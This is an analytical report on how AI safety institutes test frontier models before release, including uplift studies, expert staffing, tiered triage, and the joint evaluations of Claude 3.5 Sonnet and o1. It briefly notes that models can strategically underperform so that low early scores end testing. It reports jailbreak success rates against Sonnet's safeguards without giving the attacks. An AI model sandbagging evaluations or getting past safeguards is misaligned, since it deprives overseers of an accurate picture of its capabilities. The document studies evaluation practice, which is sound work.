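In one study, UK AISI asked people without specialist knowledge to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions) for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high for people with AI models as for those with only the internet. But carrying out a protocol takes manual skill and judgment that a written test doesn't measure.

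In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a real laboratory. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The companies' safety filters were off. Everyone worked alone in up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025.

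Participants had five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, had to choose their own materials, and could try each task as often as they liked. The people who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the internet group. The AI group did better at growing cells, with a success rate of 68.8 percent against 55.3 percent, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling data from all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so a modest benefit was likely but not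 certain.

The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, which made the models less useful in the task where these mattered most. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group also became less convinced that the models were helping them.

The result for the core tasks doesn't rule out substantial uplift, because few people in either group finished. Even if AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 percent to 13.2 percent, a trial would need about 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level.

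UK AISI reports more worrying results from its own laboratory studies. It found that novices with access to a model could succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success is hard to interpret because motivated people may both use the model more and work harder at the task. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavier use and success at growing cells.

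A study like this is far too slow for a pre-deployment test. The American executive order allows 30 days, which would have covered about half of the laboratory sessions, not counting recruitment or analysis. With full attendance, participants would have spent almost 24,000 hours in the laboratory. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session, and by then companies had released newer models. A developer would also have to trust dozens of volunteers to keep an unreleased model secret.

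Uplift studies can still improve faster tests. The AI Security Institute uses them to learn what level of model ability should cause concern, and automated tests can then check every new model for that level. Testers can also reuse beginners' questions from the studies, so that an automated test reflects how an inexperienced person would use the model. But a study of mid-2025 models can't show how much help people would get from a model that no longer makes the same mistakes. Institutes therefore have to repeat these studies from time to time to keep their automated tests meaningful.

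### Who the experts are

Institute staff lead much of the work, but few people have all the necessary skills. To test OpenAI's biology safeguards, AISI teamed people who knew how to attack AI systems with biosecurity specialists. Outside experts in offensive hacking helped AISI write the 32 private cyber tasks it used to test o1, according to US AISI and UK AISI.

Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects American civilian networks, joined the US institute's experts in reading transcripts of the o1 tests. They judged how difficult and realistic the tasks were and what the results implied about the model's usefulness in real attacks. Reading transcripts suits experts from other agencies because they can do it after the runs, without knowing how to operate the model or its scaffold.

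The US institute borrows specialists mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it set up in November 2024. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists members from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency, and the National Institutes of Health. Ten national laboratories also joined, including Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which says the taskforce's work includes evaluating models before deployment (PNNL, 2024). Through the taskforce, government specialists can join tests held under the institute's May 2026 agreements, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*.

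TRAINS gives a small institute access to experts it could not hire, some of whom know about real threats from classified work. These experts have other jobs, so they may not be available when a developer gives only a few days' notice of a new model. A weapons specialist may know which detail in an answer is dangerous but have little practice in getting a language model to perform at its best, so someone from the institute may need to join the session.

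Secrecy slows the process further. AISI gives access only to named staff who need it, and uses code names for developers and for individual pre-deployment tests. These precautions protect the developers' secrets, but they make it harder to bring in another specialist on the third day of a one-week test. An institute can save time by choosing specialists and completing their security checks before a model arrives.

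### Why sessions scale poorly

AISI usually tests each scenario only once because every session needs a person's full attention. Suppose an institute has 20 scenarios that take three hours each. Running them all once takes 60 hours, and running each one ten times, as testers often do with automated tasks, takes 600 hours, or 15 working weeks.

If a model gives dangerous help in 30 percent of conversations about a scenario, a single session will miss it 70 percent of the time, and three independent sessions will all miss it about 34 percent of the time. But a specialist who repeats a session remembers what worked before, so the attempts aren't independent. That experience helps the specialist find the model's limits, but it makes comparisons less fair with an older model that the same person tested when they had less experience. Using a different specialist avoids that problem but introduces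 differences in skill.

Institutes can save expert time by turning what specialists learn into automated tests. An expert who discovers an unexpected ability by hand can build a task around it and run it on every later model. According to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute's cyber work has moved in this direction since 2023, from probing models in conversation to capture-the-flag challenges and then to simulated attacks on whole networks.

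In 2024, US AISI and UK AISI suggested that expert probing and uplift studies might be better than automated tests for malicious code and for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up access. An attacker would probably correct the model's drafts and ask for new ones many times, so the quality of the result would depend on both the attacker and the model.

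## Deciding which models get longer tests

Institutes don't have enough expert time to spend weeks on every new model, so they have to decide which models to test and which of those to test for longer. AISI has described how it makes both decisions.

### Choosing models

The AI Security Institute admitted in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it lacked the capacity to test every released model. It chose models based on how accessible they would be and how likely they were to have harmful abilities, which it estimated partly from the amount of computing used to train them. By October 2024 it had a simpler rule, which was to focus on models likely to match or beat the best general-purpose systems of the time. The amount of training computing helps predict this because models have been observed to become more capable as developers use more of it, a pattern known as scaling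 laws.

A small team can apply this rule before it has access to a model, so it can plan ahead. But the institute acknowledged that the rule could miss other risky systems. It didn't list them, though its later work suggests some candidates.

A specialized model, such as one trained only on proteins, may need far less computing power than a leading chatbot and still be dangerous in biology. AISI's definition of advanced AI already included such narrow models in February 2024, and in October 2026 AISI published research on a safeguard for open-weight protein models.

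Some open-weight models also get longer tests, even though they are behind the frontier. AISI chose GLM-5.2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) because each was a candidate to lead open-weight models in cyber ability. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, was four to seven months behind the best closed models. A rule that selected only frontier models would have excluded both, although nobody can withdraw an open-weight model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it.

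A model can also become more dangerous after an institute has tested it. In 2024 the AI Security Institute described an approach that would repeat tests at several points in a model's life. For example, an institute would retest a model when its developer adds web search or lets customers train it further, or when outsiders discover a better scaffold or a new way around the safeguards. Each repeat would take staff time away from new models, so a team using this approach would have to be even more selective.

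These rules don't help if the developer withholds the model, as the White House asked American companies to do in autumn 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna as models covered by the request, and cites an American official who told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. If so, the models that best fit AISI's selection rule are the most likely to reach it late.

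### The three tiers

Once the institute has a model, it has to decide how long to spend testing it. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute described a triage system in which quick tests determine which models get slower tests.

| Tier | When testers use it | What they do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, light | To find possible concerns quickly | Automated tests in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting |
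| 2, standard | When Tier 1 suggests a relevant gain over the previous best models in an area of concern | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, close study of particular successes and failures, some expert sessions | One to two weeks |
| 3, elevated | When ability has jumped significantly, or Tier 2 produces concerning findings | Full expert sessions, possibly with an uplift study | Several weeks |

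The institute called this its "current pilot approach". It described the tiers as a work in progress that represented its "ideal end state", so it was not claiming that every model already went through them.

The institute intended Tier 2 for "meaningful conclusions" and warned that Tier 1 had low accuracy and gave little confidence that testers had seen a model's full capabilities. Testers therefore cannot conclude from Tier 1 alone that a model is safe.

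The published triggers contain no numbers, so staff have to judge what counts as a relevant gain or a significant jump. Because each model is compared with earlier ones, a series of small improvements could also add up to a dangerous model without any significant jump. To address this, the institute was working on capability thresholds, which are specific abilities that would indicate a severe risk. It wanted to decide in advance which test results would put a model over each threshold, so that small gains would eventually trigger a response.

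The institute already wrote and approved its methods and draft reports before starting on a model. If staff also wrote down the exact triggers at that stage, a tight release date would be less likely to influence whether they continued.

### Whether AISI still uses the tiers

AISI does not appear to have announced a final version of the scheme or a replacement. The titles and summaries on AISI's blog up to late October 2026 do not mention the tiers. This is weak evidence about whether the scheme has changed, since AISI can change its internal procedures without announcing it.

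AISI's recent work still varies in depth. For its July 2026 comparison of open-weight models, AISI did not adapt its elicitation to each model, and it acknowledged that this probably led it to slightly underestimate their abilities. Its testing on Zero Energy, the simulated network, was much more thorough. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. All three models came from OpenAI, and as of December 1 AISI had not reported Zero Energy results for any other company's models.

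Zero Energy also shows how much automated tests have changed since the light tier of 2024. It has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier network, and its designers did not plant a way in. A model can attempt a test like this without human help, yet the results may reveal more than a short expert session would. AISI now tests frontier models with several token budgets, including very large ones for the hardest tasks. An automated test can therefore belong in any tier, depending on how hard its tasks are and how much computing each attempt gets.

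Safeguards tests may never have fitted the scheme well. UK AISI got past the safeguards of every system it tested in its first two years, so its experts probably attacked safeguards routinely, without waiting for an automated test to show a problem.

### How much time triage saves

The average time a team spends on a model under the three-tier scheme is:

expected time per model = t1 + p2·t2 + p3·t3

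Here t1, t2 and t3 are the times each tier takes, and p2 and p3 are the shares of all models that reach Tiers 2 and 3. The figures below are assumptions, because AISI has given only rough times and does not appear to have published the shares. They apply to the imaginary institute from earlier sections, which receives 20 models a year and has four teams with 44 working weeks each.

- Tier 1 takes each team one week, Tier 2 adds a week and a half, and Tier 3 adds four weeks.
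- Forty percent of models reach Tier 2, and 10 percent reach Tier 3.

The expected time per model is 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 4 = 2 weeks, compared with 6.5 weeks for a full test. The table compares this case with others in which more models reach the upper tiers.

| Share reaching Tier 2 | Share reaching Tier 3 | Weeks per model | Weeks per year for each team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 2.0 | 40 |
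| 100% | 10% | 2.9 | 58 |
| 100% | 30% | 3.7 | 74 |
| 100% | 100% | 6.5 | 130 |

Each team has 44 weeks a year, which is enough to test all 20 models only in the first case. If every model got the full test, each team would finish six a year.

The first case may be too optimistic. AISI selects models that it expects to match or beat the frontier, and a gain over the previous best triggers Tier 2. If AISI selects well, many of the chosen models should reach Tier 2. The second row would then be more realistic, and the institute would fall behind even with triage. It could catch up by setting a stricter trigger, but then it would not examine some real gains more closely.

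Triage also makes test lengths more uneven. In the first case, 60 percent of models take each team one week, 30 percent take two and a half, and 10 percent take six and a half. The average is still two weeks, but one long test can hold up several models behind it. If models arrive at random and the teams test them in order, the average wait is about 17 weeks, compared with ten when every test takes two weeks. In practice, a team would interrupt a long test to do a quick one, which shortens the queue but delays the result for the model that caused the most concern.

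The tiers also run in sequence, so they work better with a long access window than a short one. Six and a half weeks is longer than the 30 days the American executive order allows. With a one-week window, like AISI's for Sonnet 4.5, the Tier 1 report might not be ready before release, and the institute could learn that the model needed expert attention only after the public had access to it.

Experts can avoid some of this delay by starting on the first or second day, before the automated scores arrive, but that reduces the saving. The AI Security Institute was also considering doing most of its tests on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the version the developer will release. It had not worked out how to define or check the resemblance.

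### Models that Tier 1 misses

The accuracy of the first test limits how well triage works. If Tier 1 fails to flag a share m of the models that warrant deeper tests, experts never examine those models under a strict version of the scheme.

If ten of the imaginary institute's 20 models warrant Tier 2, m is 20 percent, and Tier 1 raises no false alarms, then Tier 1 flags eight models, the same 40 percent as in the first case above, and misses two. The institute's records show eight models that needed a closer look and 12 that didn't, with no sign that two of the 12 were misclassified.

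A worse first test would make the institute look more efficient. If m were 50 percent, Tier 1 would flag only five models and miss five instead of two. If the number reaching Tier 3 fell in proportion, each team's work would drop from 40 weeks a year to about 33, and managers who judged the scheme by its speed would see an improvement.

Even with an m of 5 percent, the chance of missing at least one of ten such models in a year is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent, if the misses are independent.

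Weak elicitation makes m larger because it lowers the score that decides whether testing continues. Suppose a model moves to Tier 2 if it succeeds on at least 20 percent of a set of hard cyber tasks. In AISI's token-budget example, a model's score might rise from 5 to 30 percent with a larger budget. That model would stop at Tier 1 with the small budget and go on to Tier 2 with the large one. AISI warned that a difference this large could cross thresholds that matter for risk.

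Comparing models at the same small token budget can still miss some that need longer tests, because newer models tend to gain more from extra tokens. AISI estimated that one recent model could reliably complete cyber tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about four hours with 50 million. An older model that gains less from the larger budget may look almost as good with the smaller one. The institute would then mostly miss the newest models, which are the ones it most wants to catch.

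Small samples add to the error. Only eight of the 70 cyber tasks that AISI used to compare open and closed models were at expert level, the level that matters most for detecting a new ability. With five attempts at each, a model gets 40 attempts at these tasks. If two models each succeed in about half of them, a difference of up to 22 percentage points could be due to chance. AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test suite, so a short suite may happen to include too many of these tasks and understate a newer model's ability.

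A model might also score low on purpose. UK AISI found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to. This would be easy to miss in Tier 1, because a low score there leads testers to stop testing the model.

Poor access can have the same effect. Charnock and colleagues suggest deeper access for models with larger jumps in ability, but testers may need that access to discover the jump. If a developer considers a model a minor update and offers only basic access, Tier 1 is more likely to confirm that view, whether or not it is right.

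### The case for triage

Despite these problems, triage lets a small institute do some testing on every model when it can't test them all in full. If the imaginary institute ran only six full tests a year, it would leave 14 of its 20 models untested. It would also have to choose the six before seeing any results, and training compute is a cruder guide than even a weak automated test.

Automated results also help experts use their time well. In its February 2024 paper, AISI called automated tests "broad but shallow" and used them to show experts which abilities to examine. For example, a biologist can start with the areas where a model scored unexpectedly well.

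Some evidence also suggests that a light test can rank models correctly. AISI compared the open-weight models with older closed ones using 70 tasks and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 20 times as many tokens (50 million per attempt), each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. But this was one comparison in one subject, and neither open-weight model was at the frontier, where AISI has found the largest gains from extra tokens.

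DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 in a long attack on a simulated network. Overrating a model in this way takes up some expert time, but if a light test underrates a model, nobody takes a closer look. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and it can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't plan far ahead.

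### Reserving expert time

Under strict triage, experts look only where automated tests have already found something. Better tests can reduce this problem but not remove it. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems after release, has the same problem. Its second tier uses human experts to find subtle harms that automated scoring can't capture, but those experts investigate signals that the automated tier has flagged, and such harms may never produce a signal.

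In 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said a key open question was how far the results of one tier could stand in for those of a higher tier, and it mentioned false negatives as one way this could fail. AISI does not appear to have published an estimate of m since then.

An institute could respond by setting aside some expert time to test models regardless of their automated score. AISI's sources don't discuss how to divide that time, so the comparison here is an illustration. At the imaginary institute, triage takes 40 of each team's 44 weeks, leaving four. Twelve models a year go unflagged, including two that should have been flagged.

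An institute could pick two of the 12 unflagged models at random and give them Tier 2 tests, which takes each team three weeks. The chance of picking at least one of the two missed models is only about 32 percent. Alternatively, a specialist from each team could spend one day with each of the 12, which takes 2.4 weeks. Random testing would reach one in six of the missed models on average, so the one-day checks would find more if they caught at least one in five. A day seems long enough to notice an obvious ability that the suite doesn't cover, but probably not one that needs a new scaffold or a very large token budget.

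Random deep tests, by contrast, can show how often Tier 1 fails, though only slowly. At two tests a year, six clean results would take three years and would still be consistent with as many as 39 percent of unflagged models warranting deeper tests. A single bad result would be more informative, because staff could work out why Tier 1 had missed the model and correct the suite.

Random selection would also make the system harder to game. AISI keeps the details of its methods secret to prevent manipulation. A developer that learned the trigger for Tier 2 could train a model to score just below it, but the model could still be randomly selected for expert testing.

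The institute could do both on a smaller scale, spending one day with each unflagged model and running one random Tier 2 test. This would take 3.9 weeks, bringing each team's total to 43.9 of its 44 weeks. That leaves no room for a late model or a broken test, so the institute would probably have to drop a model or two from its list. Dropping one that would have stopped at Tier 1 saves each team only a week, so managers can protect the reserve most easily by setting it aside at the start of the year, before urgent tests fill the calendar.

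AISI could estimate m with less work by using tests it has already completed. For each model it has tested in depth, staff could decide whether the results from the first few days alone would have triggered Tier 2, then compare that answer with what the longer tests found. The estimate would be too low if AISI had mostly chosen models for longer tests because of their early scores, so the most useful cases would be models that got expert attention for some other reason.

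## What the joint reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 show

Outsiders can rarely check how thorough a pre-deployment test was, but two reports that the British and American institutes published in late 2024 contain enough detail to try. The first, from November 19, covers Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic had released an older model under the same name in June, so the institutes called the two the new and the old Sonnet. The second report, from December 18, covers OpenAI's o1. Both developers saw initial findings before launch, but the reports came out 28 days after the new Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

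The scores are now out of date. When o1 came out, it ranked first among the 86 models that the research group Epoch AI was tracking. It has since fallen to 124th of 248, according to Epoch AI's *o1*. The AI Security Institute reports that the best models succeeded at apprentice-level hacking tasks 9 percent of the time in late 2023 and 50 percent by 2025. The two joint reports are still useful as evidence of how much two small teams could learn from a short period of access.

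### Two sets of tests in each report

Both institutes called the exercises joint, but each ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks in its headline and described the testing as parallel in its summary. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes "separate but complementary tests". The institutes helped each other with methods and interpretation, and two of the attacks the US institute used on Sonnet's safeguards came from UK AISI.

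| Domain | Institute | Tasks | Automated or manual | New Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | US | 1,166 multiple-choice questions from the public benchmark LAB-Bench | Automated | Below human experts in three of five areas | Below human experts in four of five areas |
| Biology | UK | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Cyber | US | 40 hacking challenges from the public benchmark Cybench | Automated; experts also read transcripts of the o1 tests | Solved 32.5% | Solved 45% |
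| Cyber | UK | 47 hacking challenges, 32 of them private | Automated; staff also probed three tasks by hand with Sonnet | 90% at the easiest level, 36% at the next | 79% at the easiest level, 36% or 46% at the next |
| Software and AI development | US | Nine machine-learning tasks from the public benchmark MLAgentBench | Automated | 57% of the best human improvement | 48% of the best human improvement |
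| Software and AI development | UK | A suite of software, machine-learning and reasoning tasks | Automated; staff also read some Sonnet runs | 66% on software, 47% on reasoning | 50% on software, 57% on reasoning |
| Safeguards | US | Harmful requests from a public dataset | Autograder, which staff had adjusted by hand | Gave helpful answers to most requests under attack | No published test |
| Safeguards | UK | Harmful questions and agent tasks | Autograder, with checks by staff | Answered 72% to 78% of questions at the first try under the main attack | No published test |

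Most of this work was automated. The reports describe a specialist helping a model get past a failure only in the three tasks that AISI probed by hand.

### Sonnet's hacking tests, by machine and by hand

AISI's reviewers rated its 47 tasks by the skill a person would need to solve them. They put 29 at the "technical non-expert" level, meaning someone like a software engineer who knows little about security. Another 14 needed the skills of an apprentice with one to three years of professional experience. Within ten attempts (Pass@10), the new Sonnet solved 90 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second, compared with 82 and 29 percent for the old Sonnet.

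With only 14 apprentice-level tasks, 36 percent is five tasks and 29 percent is four, so the new model's lead at that level came from a single task. AISI also had three tasks at the level of an experienced practitioner or above that no model solved.

The new Sonnet failed at least 15 of the 47 tasks, and AISI probed three of those failures by hand. The table gives the results from US AISI and UK AISI.

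| Task | Level | What the model managed | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| My Place: gain administrator rights by exploiting three weaknesses | Practitioner to expert | Consistently found two of the three | Could not exploit the cryptographic weakness, even with hints |
| Cookie Injection: log in as an administrator and change a website | Apprentice | Sometimes suggested the right weakness | Could not write a working attack, even when testers supplied the strategy and an outline of the code |
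| DNS Cache Poisoning: redirect victims to a chosen address | Apprentice | Found every device on the network and made a correct plan once it understood the task | Could not carry out the plan, even with a tester's help |

An automated suite would record all three as failures. The probing shows that the model made progress on each task but could not turn what it had found into a working attack. A skilled attacker who could write the missing code might therefore have got more help from Sonnet than its scores suggest. A beginner probably couldn't have supplied it, since an outline of the code was not enough in one of the three cases.

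Three tasks are too few to establish that Sonnet usually failed at this stage, but they make its failures stronger evidence of a lack of ability. A poor prompt could cause a model to fail ten times alone, but it is a less likely cause when the model still fails after a specialist has explained the solution.

AISI also did not assess three of the nine cyber skills on its list: tricking people into giving up access, writing malicious code, and knowledge of critical infrastructure such as power grids. It had some tasks on planning and carrying out longer attacks, and Sonnet failed all eight that needed apprentice skills or better. AISI drew no strong conclusions from these failures because it had not designed the tests to cover those skills fully.

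AISI also checked whether Sonnet might have seen the answers in training. Sonnet did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones, which could mean that some public answers had leaked into its training data. But the private tasks may have been harder, and the sample was small. AISI treated the comparison as some evidence that leaked answers didn't explain its main conclusions.

### Public benchmarks for biology and AI development

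The US institute used public benchmarks to test abilities, so it did not have to write its own tasks. One of these, LAB-Bench, also came with scores from PhD-level experts for comparison. LAB-Bench's questions cover practical laboratory research, including DNA and protein sequences, the design of cloning experiments, and faults in laboratory protocols. The institute gave models software tools for the sequence and cloning questions because the human experts had used tools too.

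The new Sonnet scored slightly above the experts on sequences and about level with them on reading data tables. It scored clearly below them on cloning, protocols and scientific figures. The tools greatly improved its scores on the sequence questions, so a test without tools would have understated what a user could do with the model.

These results provide little evidence about weapons because the institute tested practical research skills and, as it acknowledged, left out knowledge of biological weapons. Multiple-choice questions also let a model find the answer by ruling out the others. A month later, the institute tested for this by rewriting 200 of the sequence questions so that o1 and the other models had to write their own answers. Scores generally fell in four of the five question types. The new format was also flawed, because the scoring software marked near misses as wrong, such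 as 380 when the answer was 379.

AISI also tested biology but did not publish its findings in either report. Its tests may have gone much deeper than the American multiple-choice questions, but the public cannot tell. Ilott and Leung, who led AISI at the time, wrote that the institute could not release all its results because they often contained sensitive material. That is a sensible reason to withhold details of dangerous biology, but it leaves the published results thinnest in one of the areas that matter most to the institutes.

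On MLAgentBench, a score of 0 percent meant the agent had not improved the AI model it was given, and 100 percent meant it had matched the best human result. The new Sonnet averaged 57 percent and the old one 46 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

AISI's own software tests included a hard task in which the agent had to quickly remove duplicates from a million pairs of sentences. Every model scored zero, but as with the hacking probes, manual work provided information that the score did not. Staff who read the transcripts found that the new Sonnet had tried more varied solutions than other models but had never tested its programs on a small part of the data first.

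AISI also acknowledged problems with its records for this suite. It had not run some tasks the intended number of times and may have counted some technical faults as model failures. It believed it had fixed most of these problems.

### How easily the institutes got past Sonnet's safeguards

Both institutes found that attackers could get past the new Sonnet's safeguards. AISI used attacks from earlier work without adapting them to the new model. Its main attack, which staff had developed against the old Sonnet, got answers to 78 percent of the harmful questions from a public dataset on the first try and 98 percent within five tries. On AISI's private set of questions about criminal activity, the figures were 72 and 85 percent. A different attack raised the share of harmful agent tasks the model complied with from 13 to 84 percent.

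The main attack had worked on the old Sonnet for 99 percent of the public questions. The lower figure for the new model doesn't show that Anthropic had improved its defenses, because an attack usually works best on the model it was made for. A week of adapting the attack to the new Sonnet might have raised its success rate to the same level. Another attack worked better on the new model than on the old one.

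An autograder judged whether each answer to a question complied with the request. For each combination of model, dataset and attack, AISI's staff read at least 80 randomly chosen answers that the grader had marked as compliant. Models rarely complied without an attack, so there were fewer such answers and staff read them all. Staff agreed with the grader more than 95 percent of the time, except for the main attack on the new Sonnet, where the figure was more than 90 percent. They also checked every agent task by hand.

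Even if 10 percent of the answers the grader marked as compliant were not, the main attack's first-try success rate on the public questions would only fall from 78 to 70 percent. Staff checked only the answers marked as compliant, so their audit could not find harmful answers that the grader had missed, and any of those would raise the true rate.

The US institute scored answers for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Without an attack, 98 percent of answers got the lowest score. Under each of the four attacks the institute tested, at least half scored 4 or 5.

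The safeguard results are the best supported in either report, because the two institutes reached the same conclusion with different graders and the effect was far larger than any plausible error. The tests also took little time, because existing attacks were enough. However, the institutes cautioned that a developer has other ways to prevent misuse, so weak safeguards inside the model don't by themselves show how risky it is.

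### A faulty version of o1 and a second full run

The December report covers three domains but does not assess safeguards. The version of o1 that OpenAI supplied lacked some of the protections planned for the public release, so testing its safeguards would have revealed little about the finished product.

That version also had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers. The institutes changed their prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran the full set of tests. Some problems remained, so staff went back to the development tasks, made more changes, and ran everything again, as US AISI and UK AISI describe. Rerunning o1 on the US hacking suite alone took another 400 attempts.

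The faults may still have affected the results. In Bugged Tools, one of AISI's tests, an agent must complete tasks with tools that may be broken. The earlier o1-preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts and o1 in only 24 percent. o1 seems unlikely to be that much worse than its predecessor, and its trouble with tool calls could explain much of the gap. The test also lowered o1's software engineering average, which was 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the new Sonnet. Without Bugged Tools, the averages would be about 54 and 66 percent, so o1's deficit would shrink from 17 points to 12.

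The repairs probably took time that AISI could have used for deeper testing. The British part of the report contains no results from manual probing of o1. For one skill, advising an attacker on how to avoid detection, AISI relied on earlier tests of o1-preview and inferred that o1 could probably do the same. AISI wrote that it could not assess "the ceiling of capabilities for o1" because of time constraints and the limitations of the exercise. It thought more elicitation and manual probing would have produced more insight.

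According to US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, the US institute had its own specialists and others from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the hacking tests. They gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what o1 might contribute to real attacks, which the report doesn't include. Specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

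OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its system card for o1 but left out the results.

### Whether the scores can separate the models

In the US hacking tests, o1 solved 18 of the 40 tasks within ten attempts and the new Sonnet solved 14, or 45 percent against 35. The institute gave standard errors of 8.0 and 7.6 points. A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an average, and here most of it comes from the choice of tasks. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be:

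√(8.0² + 7.6²) = 11.0 points

The actual difference was 10 points, less than one standard error. But both models attempted the same 40 tasks, so a task-by-task comparison is fairer. According to the report, o1 solved every task that any other model solved. It therefore solved all 14 tasks that Sonnet solved plus four more, and the two models' outcomes differed only on those four.

A sign test uses only the tasks on which the models differ. If the models were equally good, each of the four would be like a coin toss, and the chance that all four would favor the same model is:

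2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

A result usually counts as significant if this number is below 0.05. Four tasks therefore suggest that o1 was better but are not enough to show it. Six tasks out of six would have given 0.03. If o1 had kept its lead of one task in ten, the institute would have needed about 60 tasks to reach significance.

Three of the four extra tasks were cryptography challenges that only o1 solved. The institutes' summary called o1 largely "on par" with the other models except for added abilities in cryptography. One of the three tasks is strong evidence of those abilities, because o1 solved it in all ten attempts. It solved the second in three of ten attempts and the third in only one, so it could easily have failed all ten attempts at the third if tested again. The finding is real but narrow, since o1 solved six of the suite's 15 cryptography tasks.

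AISI's hacking tests put the new Sonnet ahead of o1, the reverse of the American results. At the easiest level, Sonnet solved 90 percent of tasks and o1 solved 79 percent, but AISI considered o1 to be within the margin of error of the best other models.

The December report also gives two different scores for o1 at the apprentice level. Its summary of the cyber results gives 46 percent, equal to Sonnet's score, but its detailed results and the institutes' public summary give 36 percent. The detailed results mention 13 apprentice-level tasks. Six of 13 is 46 percent, but no whole number of tasks out of 13 gives 36 percent. The report also lists 36 percent as o1's apprentice-level score for finding weaknesses, a narrower skill, so someone may have copied that figure into the wrong place. If so, the two models tied, and the public summary understated o1's score.

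The new Sonnet's own scores also changed between the reports, although the model was the same.

| Test | New Sonnet in November | New Sonnet in December |
|---|---|---|
| US hacking tasks, average success per attempt | 26.5% | 29.8% |
| US hacking tasks, solved within ten attempts | 32.5% | 35% |
| UK apprentice-level hacking tasks, solved within ten attempts | 36% | 46% |
| US machine-learning tasks, average score | 57% | 49% |

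The 3.3-point difference in the first row is more likely to come from a change in the agent or its setup than from chance. Based on the November scores for each task, chance differences between two rounds of attempts would typically shift the average by only about one point. The standard error that the institutes reported is about twice the 3.3-point difference, but it mostly reflects which tasks they chose, and the tasks hadn't changed. The institutes noted in December that their error bars did not include the effect of using a different agent design.

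The shift also affects the comparison with o1, which succeeded in 34.5 percent of attempts. o1 led Sonnet's December score by 4.7 percentage points, but would have led its November score by 8.0.

The machine-learning scores changed even more. Between the reports, the US institute raised the message limit from 60 to 100, capped tool run time at two hours, and changed how an agent ended its attempt. The December report mentions nine tasks but lists scores for only eight. On those eight, the new Sonnet's score fell from 58 to 49 percent, the old Sonnet's from 44 to 30, and GPT-4o's from 31 to 24. Because all three scores fell, the new rules probably caused the drop. The old Sonnet lost 14 points, more than the 11-point gap between the two Sonnets in November.

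Both reports are therefore right to warn that their scores "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". But the same general warnings cover every finding, so they don't help readers tell the weak results, such as a gap of a few points between two models, from the strong ones, such as the successful attacks on Sonnet's safeguards.

### Limits of time and limits of the tasks

Both reports blame limited time for much of what they leave open. More days would have solved only some of the problems.

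| Limit | Main constraint | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No published results from probing o1 by hand | Calendar time and experts | A longer window or more specialists |
| One basic agent design | People and calendar time | Building several designs before the model arrived |
| Tool faults in o1 | Access | A version closer to the one OpenAI released |
| Only one answer per DNA sequence question | Computing costs | A larger budget |
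| Scores too imprecise to separate similar models | Task set | More tasks |
| Three cyber skills without a proper test | Task set | New tests and studies with people |
| Few expert-level hacking tasks | Task set | Harder tasks |
| No published UK biology results | Secrecy | A decision to release a summary |

Even when an institute has enough time, cost can limit how thoroughly it tests a model, as the DNA questions show. When the US institute ran o1 20 times on each of the 33 cloning questions and took its most common answer, o1 matched the human experts. The institute didn't try this on the 600 sequence questions because it would have had to pay for 12,000 answers per model, compared with 660 for cloning. The institutes also spent much less on each task than a person would have cost, so they may have understated what a user with a larger budget could do.

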